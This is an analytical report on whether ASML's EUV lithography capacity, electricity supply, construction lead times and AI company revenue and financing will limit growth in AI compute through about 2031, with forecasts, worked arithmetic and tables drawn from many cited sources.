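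| About 370 GW | Total stock by 2031 | Europe 2031 |
| 780–870 GW | All output from 2026 to 2031, if every EUV machine served AI | Europe 2031 |
| 390–430 GW | The same, if half of them did | Europe 2031 |

The 435 GW figure comes from the spreadsheet behind the April 2025 forecast, but it does not fit well with that forecast's reasoning. Dean projected that the stock would grow by 33 GW, from 29 GW in 2026 to 62 GW in 2027. If yearly additions then grew 1.25x per year, in line with the wafer limit, the stock would reach only about 220 GW in 2030. Reaching 435 GW would require much faster growth in chip production or chips that each drew far more power.

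The AI Futures Project later lowered its forecast to 300 GW, according to an early version of the Europe 2031 forecast. It did this even though the build-out had run ahead of its 2025 projection, which put the stock at 15 GW in 2025. Europe 2031 estimates that the world had about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026, though the two may count data centres differently.

Europe 2031 extended the AI Futures Project's forecast by a year, from 300 GW in 2030 to 373 GW in 2031, using a logistic curve, which flattens as it approaches a limit. Annual growth in the stock falls from 2.2x now to 1.25x in 2031. Europe 2031 attributes the slowdown to supply bottlenecks, mainly in EUV machines.

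But its own figures leave a lot of EUV capacity unused by AI. Patel's machine counts at the start of each year imply a maximum total output of about 820 GW for 2026 to 2031, in the middle of Europe 2031's range. Growing the stock from 30 GW to 373 GW would use about 42% of that. In 2031 alone, the stock would grow by 73 GW, compared with a maximum output of about 200 GW. Even with some chips needed to replace old ones, AI would use well under half of the world's EUV capacity.

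If AI companies outbid phone makers for EUV capacity as completely as they are doing on N3, the stock in 2031 could be well above 370 GW, provided that memory, packaging and electricity kept up. Europe 2031 calls its assumption of a 50% share conservative, so its low growth rate for 2031 is weaker evidence of a physical limit than it first appears. Todd's 20% and Europe 2031's ceiling both rest on Patel's interview, so an error in his machine counts would affect all of these estimates.

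### Getting more from the same machines

Patel left faster machines out of his calculation to keep it simple. ASML plans to raise the power of its light source from 500 watts to 1,000, and has more than doubled its machines' output over the years. If the average machine in 2030 handled 100 wafers an hour instead of 75, the ceiling would rise from 200 GW to about 270 GW. Average speed would rise more slowly than the speed of the newest model, because hundreds of older machines would still be in use and chipmakers can only partly upgrade them.

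New memory designs could also help. Memory makers plan to stack memory cells vertically within a chip, as they already do for phone storage, which would let each EUV pass produce many more bits. Patel expects this at the end of the decade or early in the next, after the makers have re-equipped their factories. For now, though, lithography is taking a growing share of the cost of each memory wafer.

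Chipmakers could also make AI chips on older production lines that don't need EUV machines. Patel's interviewer pointed out that Nvidia's B100 is only about three times as fast on 16-bit calculations as the A100, which TSMC made on a 7-nanometre process. Part of that gain came from better design, which engineers could repeat on the older process. Patel replied that rated speed understates the gap, because a large model runs on many chips at once and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. He said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips run leading open models about 20 times better than the older Hopper generation at a speed that suits users.

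That example partly supports the interviewer's argument. TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell on essentially the same process, so the 20-fold gain came from design and networking. Patel accepts that designers could bring some, but not all, of those improvements to 7-nanometre chips. He thinks companies may use older factories if compute becomes valuable enough, even though the chips would cost more and use more power.

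### Paying ASML more

EUV machines are cheap compared with the data centres that use their chips. The three and a half machines needed to make a gigawatt's worth of AI chips in a year cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $50 billion. If ASML doubled its prices, a gigawatt would cost only 2.4% more, even if one year's chips had to cover the whole cost of the machines. If that cost were spread over ten years of use, the increase would be about 0.2%. AI companies could therefore afford to pay ASML several times as much.

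More money would not quickly produce more machines, however. Each one has more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on about 5,100 suppliers. The German company Zeiss makes the optics, including about 18 mirrors per machine, each coated with many extremely thin layers that must be almost free of defects. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, all highly specialised. ASML builds and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and tests it again, which takes many months.

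Higher prices would help mainly by giving ASML and its suppliers a reason to expand. Patel suggests an investor could offer ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten machines two years later, then sell that right once chipmakers realised how scarce the machines were. He doubts ASML would agree. It has never raised its prices by more than its machines have improved.

### Chinese lithography

China could eventually break ASML's monopoly, but probably too late to raise the 2030 limit on AI chip production. Export controls have kept EUV machines out of the country, and it makes its most advanced chips with imported DUV machines. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates when China could replace these imports with its own machines, based on how long ASML took to make the same progress.

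Commercial development of EUV began in 1997, and TSMC started using the machines for 5-nanometre production in 2020, 23 years later. China's effort began in 2015 or 2021, depending on which programme counts as the start, so the same interval gives 2038 or 2044. A second method starts from the prototype China had in 2025, which is roughly equal, according to the forecast, to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008. Those machines came 12 to 14 years before commercial 5-nanometre production, which gives 2037 to 2039 for China. For DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips, the same methods give dates between 2032 and 2038.

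ASML is the only example of a company developing EUV lithography, so these dates are a starting point for a forecast and could be wrong by years. China knows which approaches worked, has recruited former ASML employees and can take apart the machines it already has. The state is also preparing to invest $48 billion in the chip industry through a fund whose targets include lithography. But China's suppliers have much less experience than ASML's, and Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to use inferior domestic machines.

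Patel is more optimistic that China will make its own DUV machines, and thinks it will certainly do so by 2030. He expects China to have working EUV machines by then but not to produce many. The two views of EUV are compatible, because ASML had working machines for 13 years before chipmakers used them commercially. If transformative AI has not arrived by the mid-2030s, Chinese machines could become an important source of growth that calculations based on ASML leave out.

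### Why suppliers expand cautiously

Many booms in the chip industry have ended in gluts. Factories and machines last for many years, so a supplier that expands for a boom may be left with idle equipment afterward. Patel says TSMC would rather give capacity to makers of ordinary processors than to makers of AI chips, because it expects the processor makers' demand to be steadier.

This caution increases along the supply chain. AI companies know how much compute they want, Nvidia plans for somewhat less, and its suppliers plan for less again, in some cases half. Information about demand also spreads slowly. Patel says SemiAnalysis predicted in 2024 that reasoning models would need much more memory. Memory prices took about a year to reflect this, and memory makers took another three to six months to start building factories. Their caution would look wise if AI failed to earn enough to pay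 for the build-out.

ASML has since become less cautious. It had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). In October 2026 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that this would not fully meet demand and that the company was looking for ways to expand further (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026). ASML had begun building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September. Some customers already want to order machines for 2029 and 2030 (International Business Times, *ASML Says AI Chip Demand Is Stretching Into 2030*, 2026).

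The 30% increases are for ASML's overall capacity. If they also applied to EUV machines, production would rise from 70 machines in 2026 to 91 in 2027 and 118 in 2028, passing Patel's estimate for the end of the decade two years early. If production then stayed flat, chipmakers would have about 790 machines at the end of 2030, enough for about 225 GW a year instead of 200 GW. If production instead kept growing by 30% a year until 2030, chipmakers would have about 910 machines, enough for 260 GW.

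The effect on growth would be larger. If production stayed flat at 118 machines a year, the stock would grow by about 15% in 2031, much as in Patel's version. If production kept rising by 30% a year, the stock would grow by about 28% in both 2029 and 2030. If chips also improved by 30% a year, yearly output of AI compute could grow about 1.66x, compared with 1.56x in Todd's pessimistic case.

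## Estimating how much electricity can be supplied

AI chips cannot run until a data centre can power them, and they account for less than half of the electricity an AI data centre uses. An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts. Networking, cooling, ordinary processors and power distribution raise the total to about 1,700 watts per chip, so Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to estimate the power of a whole site. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to New York State's peak demand.

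Forecasters compare AI's electricity demand with either the capacity of power stations or their actual output. American power stations could produce about 1,200 GW if all of them ran at once, but they averaged 477 GW in 2023. A gigawatt of AI running non-stop is 0.08% of that capacity and 0.21% of average output.

### The 2024 baseline

In August 2024 Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which became the usual starting point for this question. It considered four possible limits on the largest training run of 2030: power, chips, data, and latency (the unavoidable delay as data passes through a model's layers). For power and chips, Epoch estimated the 2030 supply, worked out how much of it one developer could use for a single run, and converted the result into FLOP.

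To estimate demand, they started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

16,000 × 1,700 watts = 27 megawatts (MW)

If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run of 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a 5,000-fold increase. The researchers expected power to grow far less, because chips would become four times as efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers would double efficiency again, and runs would last three times as long.

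5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) = 208

208 × 27 MW = 5.6 GW, or roughly 6 GW

American data centres of all kinds had a capacity of about 40 GW. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to 90 GW by 2030, and other uses would need 60 GW of it, leaving 30 GW for AI. The researchers guessed that the best-supplied company would control a third of that AI capacity and could devote 80% of its share, or about 8 GW, to one training run. Their full range was 2 to 45 GW.

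| Limit | Supply available to AI training by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text, or their equivalent in images and video) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
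| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power was likely to be the first constraint, followed by chips. But the researchers thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would still be possible under the power limit, so fourfold growth could continue until 2030.

The supply estimate now looks much too low. The researchers deliberately assumed that power for data centres would grow no faster than utilities and analysts expected. If half of the world's AI capacity is in the United States, the country had about 15 GW at the end of 2025. At the current growth rate of 2.2x a year, it would pass 30 GW around the end of 2026, four years earlier than estimated.

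*AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, raised the estimated power demand of the largest training run to about 10 GW. It no longer treated power as the limit most likely to be reached first, partly because developers had begun training models across several data centres. Instead, it listed energy as one of several credible reasons for a slowdown, alongside chip shortages, nervous investors and tight regulation. Runs above a few gigawatts might still prove logistically impossible by 2030, according to the report.

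### The largest single system

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar projection using data on about 500 AI supercomputers. The power needs of the leading ones had doubled every 13 months since 2019, and their hardware cost had grown 1.9x a year. In March 2025 the largest was xAI's Colossus, which needed 300 MW and had cost $7 billion. If both trends continued, the leading supercomputer in June 2030 would need about 29 times as much power and cost about 29 times as much.

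300 MW × 29 ≈ 9 GW

$7 billion × 29 ≈ $200 billion

The buildings would cost another $90 billion. Pilz and colleagues thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but considered power the main constraint, because no industrial site had ever used close to 9 GW.

So far, companies are ahead of this projection, which put the largest system at 600 MW in June 2026. By May 2026, Epoch AI's database listed a 1.1 GW site in New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. That is slightly more than Pilz and colleagues projected for June 2027.

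Since mid-2024, the power demand of the largest AI site has doubled every ten months. If that continued, the largest site in June 2030 would need about 33 GW, more than New York State's peak demand. The largest American power plant can generate about 7 GW, and the country's biggest transmission corridors carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Growth at single sites therefore has to slow within a few years, even if the industry's total power demand keeps rising.

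### Why published estimates differ

Forecasts for a single training run depend heavily on how long runs last. The arithmetic is

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

If compute grows 4.5x a year, chips do 1.4x more work per watt each year, and training runs lengthen by 1.4x a year, the power each run needs grows 2.3x a year. If runs lengthen by only 1.15x a year, because developers want newer methods sooner, power grows 2.8x. A 100 MW run in 2025 would become a 6 GW run in 2030 in the first case and a 17 GW run in the second. Because of this uncertainty about run length, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American power industry's research body, gave a range of 4 to 16 GW in August 2025. They said developers might also respond to a limit on run length by accepting slower growth in compute.

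National and worldwide forecasts differ more because they count different things.

| Forecast for 2030 | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI and EPRI, 2025 | American AI capacity | Over 50 GW |
| Ostrovsky, 2026 | American AI power demand | Up to 100 GW |
| EPRI, 2026 | Electricity used by all American data centres | 9–17% of the national total |
| RAND, 2025 | Worldwide AI capacity | Up to 327 GW |

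*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reaches the 100 GW figure by assuming that current trends continue. The percentages come from EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) and are 60% higher than the institute's previous range. Data centres rarely run at full capacity. At 60% of capacity, 100 GW of AI data centres would use about 13% of average American electricity output, which is within EPRI's range. At full capacity, they would use 21%, which is more than EPRI's highest scenario for all data centres.

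ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites an estimate from the think tank RAND of 68 GW for AI worldwide by 2027. That once looked extreme, but growth of 2.2x from 30 GW at the end of 2025 would give 66 GW a year later.

### From 4% to 40% of American electricity

Todd's figure for AI's use in 2028 is at least 4% of American electricity, or about 19 GW on average. AI will probably reach that share sooner, since Ostrovsky put AI's share at a few percent by mid-2026. Tenfold growth from 19 GW would bring AI's use to about 190 GW, or 40% of current American output.

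If AI compute grew 4x a year and energy efficiency improved 1.4x a year, AI's power use would grow 2.9x a year. In 2.2 years, power use would rise tenfold and compute 21-fold. Starting from 4% of American electricity in 2028, AI would need 40% in 2030.

The 40% share is less of a barrier than it sounds, because the country can generate more electricity and companies can build in other countries. World electricity demand averages about 2,600 GW, so 190 GW would be about 7% of it.

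### What stands in the way

American electricity output has barely grown for decades because demand has barely grown. McKinsey's *Powering AI* estimates that new data centres now require almost 30 GW of additional power each year. From 2000 to 2010 the United States added a net 250 GW of gas power, or 25 GW a year, so the task is large but has a precedent. In 2024 Epoch AI thought that companies could build gas and solar plants in under two years.

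**Turbines.** That timetable holds only for a company that can get a turbine. Demand from data centres has created a backlog of orders, according to Latitude Media. In October 2026, The Week's *Data centers* (2026) still listed a lack of gas turbines among the causes of delay at several billion-dollar projects.

Before a power plant or data centre can connect to the grid, the grid operator has to study how it would change power flows and whether the network needs upgrades. In 2005 the median power plant waited less than 20 months. The wait has since reached 55 months, according to Works in Progress, a magazine that regards connection as the real shortage. Large data centres also wait more than 55 months, although Epoch AI estimates that a company can build one in two years or less.

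Equipment is also slow to arrive. Transformers used to take 24 to 30 months and now take four or five years, according to *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from NYU DRI, a New York University research institute. New transmission lines take about ten years.

Permitting can hold up data centres and their power supply. In 2026 New Mexico's regulators blocked a gas pipeline that was to supply Oracle's Project Jupiter. Oracle issued a force majeure notice, which companies normally reserve for disasters, to protect itself legally if the project was late or never finished. Google halted work on two data centres in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review.

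The Week also cites shortages of skilled workers. First-time developers are building almost half of the planned American capacity, and their inexperience may make the shortages worse.

Local residents object to data centres because of pollution and higher bills. The complaint about pollution is well supported in Memphis, where nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply near Colossus after xAI installed gas turbines. The evidence on bills is mixed. Ostrovsky reports that between 2020 and 2025, electricity prices often rose less than the national average in states with many data centres. But in early 2026, data centres accounted for up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest.

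The Week describes community opposition as widespread, and a Microsoft project in Michigan is in doubt amid local permitting delays. Opposition in one place can move a project to the next county without stopping it. Opposition becomes more serious as it spreads, because companies choose sites mainly for their power and have few good alternatives. EPRI expects that by 2030 data centres could use over 20% of the electricity in seven more states, which would give many more voters a reason to care about data centres.

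### How much the delays cost

Companies are already finishing much less than they plan. NYU DRI reported in 2026 that nearly half of the 12 GW of American data-centre capacity planned for the year faced delay or cancellation. Stonepeak's *The Grid Can't Wait and Neither Can America* puts the planned total at 16 GW, of which builders had started only about 5 GW. Stonepeak invests in infrastructure and has a financial interest in the shortage, but Goldman Sachs also estimates that companies may complete only half of planned capacity in the near term.

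Even failure rates as high as these do not slow growth if they stay constant. Suppose planned additions double every year and half of them arrive a year late. Each year, companies complete half of that year's plan and half of the previous year's, which was half as large, so completed additions also double every year.

½ + (½ × ½) = ¾

Companies always complete three-quarters of the current plan, so completions still double every year and the industry runs about five months behind schedule. If companies cancel half of their projects outright, it runs a year behind.

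Growth falls only when the share of projects that fails keeps rising. If cancellations rose from 50% to 75% in one year, they would fully offset that year's doubling. Local opposition could slow growth if it blocked a larger share of projects each year.

### Why companies can pay their way around a shortage

Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. In 2024, Epoch AI priced an H100 at $30,000 and calculated that building enough gas plant capacity to power it would cost $1,500 to $4,000, and running the plant would cost about $2,000 more. At most, power added 20% to the cost of the hardware. Epoch AI expected this figure to reach 40% by 2030, because chips were getting cheaper faster than they were getting more energy-efficient.

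That increase has not happened so far. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* put the cost of a 1 GW data centre at $30 billion and the cost of a gas plant to power it at $3.5 billion, which adds 12%. At Patel's more recent estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, the same plant would add 7%. An AI company could pay double for generation and still lose less than if it left its chips idle for a year.

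Some developers already pay extra to avoid the grid. xAI used on-site gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre into operation in 122 days. This gets harder at larger scales because a gigawatt of gas generation needs a major pipeline, which can run into problems, as Project Jupiter's did. As of October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power. Most developers treat on-site generation as a stopgap until they get a grid connection.

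The grid also has unused capacity, because utilities build it to meet peaks in demand that last only a few hours a year. If new data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, equivalent to shutting down for 22 hours, the existing American grid could supply another 76 GW. The Council on Foreign Relations gives a figure of roughly 100 GW, citing a Duke University report. Both estimates are for the whole country, and some sites would still need new power lines. Data centres would also have to agree to cut their use when asked, which few do now.

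### Training across several sites

If no single location can supply 10 GW, a developer can split a training run across many sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes an example with 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each is next to a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of dedicated fibre-optic cable links them.

The method is data parallelism, in which every site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of each batch of training data. The sites then exchange their calculated adjustments, combine them, and apply the same update to every copy. In the example, a batch takes 4.8 seconds to process. A signal crosses the network in 24 milliseconds, but sending updates for all 72 trillion of the model's adjustable numbers brings the exchange to about 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips sat idle during every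 exchange, a 100-day run would take less than five extra days.

The network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Real projects may cost more. Microsoft alone has signed fibre deals worth over $10 billion, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, although those cables will probably carry other traffic too.

The best public test is much smaller. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips, split evenly between Chicago and Virginia, about 1,000 km apart, and kept over 96% of the efficiency of a single site. OpenAI and Google have trained leading models across several data centres, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that neither has disclosed how far apart the sites were.

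Companies still prefer large campuses. A network of sites adds points of failure and needs permits in many places, and future training methods might require faster communication than long cables allow. Epoch AI expects companies to build sites of up to a few gigawatts first and link them when they cannot get more power in one place. Reinforcement learning makes linking easier because much of the work is separate attempts at problems, which chips in different places can run with little communication.

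Splitting a training run across several sites means it is no longer limited by the power available at one site, but it does not reduce the total power needed. A country's total electricity supply can still limit how many AI chips it can run.

### Delay or slower growth

Power seems more likely to delay growth than to limit it for long, at least at the rates of chip production that forecasters expect. Many companies can build power plants, and AI developers can choose between gas, solar, batteries and spare grid capacity. By contrast, only ASML makes the EUV machines needed to produce advanced chips, and it cannot expand quickly at any price.

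The required rate of construction supports this view. Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 GW of AI compute worldwide in 2031. If half of it were in the United States, the country would have to add about 170 GW in six years, or 28 GW a year, slightly more than it added during the gas boom of the 2000s. Builders could fall a year or two behind this schedule, but the delay would probably not grow every year.

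Power would limit growth if chipmakers came close to the EUV ceiling of 200 GW a year. Putting half of that in the United States would require the country to add 100 GW a year, four times its pace in the 2000s. Epoch AI warned in a 2024 study that expanding beyond about 100 GW in total would take "unprecedented effort". Chips piling up in warehouses would be one sign that power had become the limit. Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant has warned investors that this could happen, but chipmakers have not yet reported it.

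If chip production slows around 2030, demand for new power will also grow more slowly. In Todd's pessimistic case, each year's new chips provide 1.56x as much computing power as the previous year's. If they also do 1.4x as much work per watt, the amount of new power needed each year grows by only about 11%.

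## Allowing for cost, revenue and construction times

AI companies may slow their purchases of compute while chips and electricity are still available. They have to commit money years before a data centre earns anything, and as projects grow, they risk more and wait longer. In December 2026 SemiAnalysis expected companies outside China to install 38 GW of new AI capacity in 2028, according to *SemiAnalysis大幅下调2028年AI算力需求预测* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The world's EUV machines could print chips for about 121 GW a year by 2028 if they all served AI, based on Patel's machine counts.

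### Epoch AI's lead-time model

In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to estimate how much this would slow growth. They expect investors to pay for a modest increase in compute, perhaps tenfold, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to pay for the next one. A company could in principle expand its compute a thousandfold in one go, but that would cost at least a thousand times as much, and overestimating the returns would be ruinous. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. GATE, an economic model of AI, implies that the best policy is to invest $25 trillion immediately, but Edelman and Ho consider this result dubious.

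Each of these steps takes longer than the last, because larger projects need things that take longer to build.

| What the company needs | Size of its compute investment | Lead time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 | Google Cloud takes reservations up to three days before use |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months | Meta took 6 months to add 10,000 A100s |
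| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | xAI built Colossus in 122 days, an exception |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | Crusoe planned to reach 1.2 GW at Abilene in two years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | ASML takes 12–18 months to deliver equipment |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | TSMC's Arizona factory needed about 3 years for construction alone |

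From the first row to the last, investment grows 10,000-fold (four tenfold increases) and the lead time rises from nothing to between four and five years. Edelman and Ho therefore add about one year of lead time for each tenfold increase in investment. The rule is rough, and they don't apply it consistently. Near the end of the article, they say lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", which implies that their central estimate is eight months, not a year.

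They applied the rule to OpenAI, which had compute worth about $15 billion in mid-2025 and was increasing it by 2.2x a year. On that trend, the time needed to reach $1 trillion is

log(1,000 / 15) / log 2.2 = 1.82 / 0.342 = 5.3 years

which gives late 2030. Edelman and Ho calculated that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

Their published figures do not reproduce that date. OpenAI needs 1.82 tenfold increases, so one extra year for each adds 1.8 years. Edelman and Ho say the delays accumulate but give no formula. If the first tenfold increase took one extra year and the next took two, the total delay would be 1 + (2 × 0.82) = 2.6 years. Adding the entire lead time of a new chip factory to the 2030 date does give 2035, but that counts some of the waiting twice, because OpenAI was already growing 2.2x a year at a scale where projects took two or three years.

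| Extra lead time | OpenAI reaches $1 trillion | Average growth in dollars per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Late 2030 | 2.2x |
| 4 months per tenfold increase | Mid-2031 | 2.0x |
| 8 months per tenfold increase | Early 2032 | 1.9x |
| 1 year per tenfold increase | Second half of 2032 | 1.8x |
| 1 year for the first, 2 years for the second | Mid-2033 | 1.7x |
| Published estimate | About 2035 | About 1.55x |

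A delay of one to three years is easier to defend than one of nearly five. If OpenAI's spending on compute grew 1.8x a year and each dollar bought 1.4x as much compute as the year before, its computing speed would grow 2.5x a year instead of 3.1x.

Longer lead times reduce growth most when it is fast, so they can help to end a boom but matter much less once growth is slow. At 4x a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.7 years, and adding a year to that cuts growth to 2.4x a year. At 1.5x a year, a tenfold increase takes 5.7 years, and adding a year cuts growth only to 1.4x.

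So far, OpenAI's spending has grown faster than the model's starting trend. In mid-2025 the company was spending about $13 billion a year on compute. At the trend's 2.2x annual growth, that would have reached $29 billion a year by mid-2026. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025.

The model missed this partly because AI companies commit to the next stage before they see the returns on the last one. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026 Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annualised revenue. Lead times still cost the company money, because it rents extra compute on short contracts at much higher prices while it waits for its long-term capacity.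 Anthropic gave this as the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

### When revenue could pay for larger clusters

Revenue has grown even faster than spending. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $2.1 billion a year at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Their revenue grew 3.1x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and has grown at an annual rate of 7.5x in 2026. The totals are slightly inflated, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms while OpenAI counts only its own share.

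To estimate what such revenue can pay for, a forecaster needs to know how much of it goes on compute. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned $17 billion, and its bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so the share was a little under 60%. Suppose a company spends 60% of its revenue on compute and pays for a cluster over five years. Ignoring interest and running costs, it can afford a cluster worth

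0.6 × 5 = 3 times its annual revenue

A $1 trillion cluster then requires revenue of about $333 billion a year. If OpenAI and Anthropic earned equal revenue, their combined total would have to reach $667 billion a year before either could afford one.

The table gives four cases, all starting from $105 billion in August 2026. Revenue triples every year in the first case (200% growth) and doubles every year in the second (100% growth). In the two fading cases, growth halves each year until it settles at 25%, about the rate of a large, mature technology company.

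| Cost of one company's cluster | Combined revenue needed | 3x a year | 2x a year | 3x, fading | 2x, fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $200 billion | Early 2027 | Mid-2027 | Early 2027 | Mid-2027 |
| $1 trillion | $667 billion | Spring 2028 | Spring 2029 | Autumn 2028 | End of 2031 |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | Spring 2029 | Late 2030 | End of 2032 | Late 2036 |

Halving growth once delays the trillion-dollar cluster by only a year. If growth keeps halving, the delay is much longer, especially for the largest clusters. The growth in the first column can't continue for long. At 3x a year, as You and Bye point out, revenue would equal today's world economy in about six years.

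These are the dates when a company could afford the payments. If it waited until then to order, it would get the cluster two to five years later, so it has to order based on a revenue forecast. The longer the lead time, the more an error in forecast growth compounds. Suppose a company plans for its revenue to triple every year, but revenue only doubles. After two years it earns about 44% of what it expected. After four years, roughly the time needed to build a chip factory, it earns about 20%.

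The 60% figure is also too generous for OpenAI, whose planned $50 billion of compute spending in 2026 exceeds its recent revenue. Its revenue rose nearly 50% from the second quarter to the third, to $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*), but its adjusted losses also widened (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). OpenAI relies on investors to cover the difference, so their expectations of future revenue matter as much as the revenue itself.

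### Slower revenue growth in late 2026

Those expectations worsened in the autumn. SemiAnalysis tracks how much annualised revenue AI developers add each quarter. It estimates that they added $35 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $33 billion in the third, and expects $20 billion to $25 billion in the fourth. You and Bye put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $55 billion a year at the end of March. Adding SemiAnalysis' figures to that gives a rough growth rate for each quarter:

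| Quarter of 2026 | Annualised revenue at start | Added | Growth in quarter | Equivalent annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | $55 billion | $35 billion | 64% | About 7x |
| Third | $90 billion | $33 billion | 37% | About 3.5x |
| Fourth (forecast) | $123 billion | $20–25 billion | 16–20% | About 2x |

SemiAnalysis may include other developers, but these two earn most of the industry's revenue. If the fourth-quarter forecast is right, the columns that start at 2x are now the better guide. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The company was nearly 20% below its own projections for the quarter.

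SemiAnalysis attributes the slowdown to a nearly saturated market for AI coding tools and to falling prices. Customers are using more AI but paying less per unit. Anthropic's filing shows the same price pressure on a smaller scale. Price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

A few months of data are weak evidence of a lasting change in revenue growth. Revenue jumped in late 2025, when coding agents became good enough to sell widely. You and Bye compare this to the launch of ChatGPT, after which OpenAI's growth fell from more than tenfold a year to threefold. Another advance, such as agents that can do most office work, could speed up growth again. If no such advance is close, the industry may be starting to mature.

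### Falling shares and a lower spending forecast

Investors had already become more cautious. Nvidia's shares fell by more than 25% between July and late November, and those of Intel, Marvell and the equipment makers Applied Materials and KLA fell by more than half, according to *重磅报告突袭！GPU资本开支预测遭下调* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and the Democrats' midterm victory, which might slow data-centre construction.

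On 13 November SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. It lowered the 2030 figure from $1.531 trillion to $923 billion, according to *SemiAnalysis大幅下修AI算力预测*, an article from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. The old figure for 2029 in the table below is calculated from the size of the cut.

| Year | Old forecast | New forecast | Cut | Growth in new forecast |
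|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Almost the same | $392 billion | – | – |
| 2027 | $775 billion | $627 billion | 19% | 60% |
| 2028 | $1.04 trillion | $758 billion | 28% | 21% |
| 2029 | About $1.35 trillion | $796 billion | 41% | 5% |
| 2030 | $1.531 trillion | $923 billion | 40% | 16% |

SemiAnalysis cut its forecast mainly because AI developers were adding revenue more slowly and lenders and shareholders were less willing to fund AI infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). Delays to 5.8 GW of American data-centre capacity mattered less. SemiAnalysis does not tend to exaggerate delays. In an earlier reply to press reports, it called the claim that half of 2026 capacity would arrive late or never "quite amusing".

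Financing has tightened most for projects without the backing of a large cloud company. Nvidia sells many chips to small cloud companies, which now find it harder to borrow. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast for Nvidia's 2030 computing revenue by 66%. Broadcom, which designs custom chips for Google and others, can guarantee its customers' borrowing. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast for Broadcom's custom-chip revenue by only 11% over five years and did not change its forecast for the number of chips.

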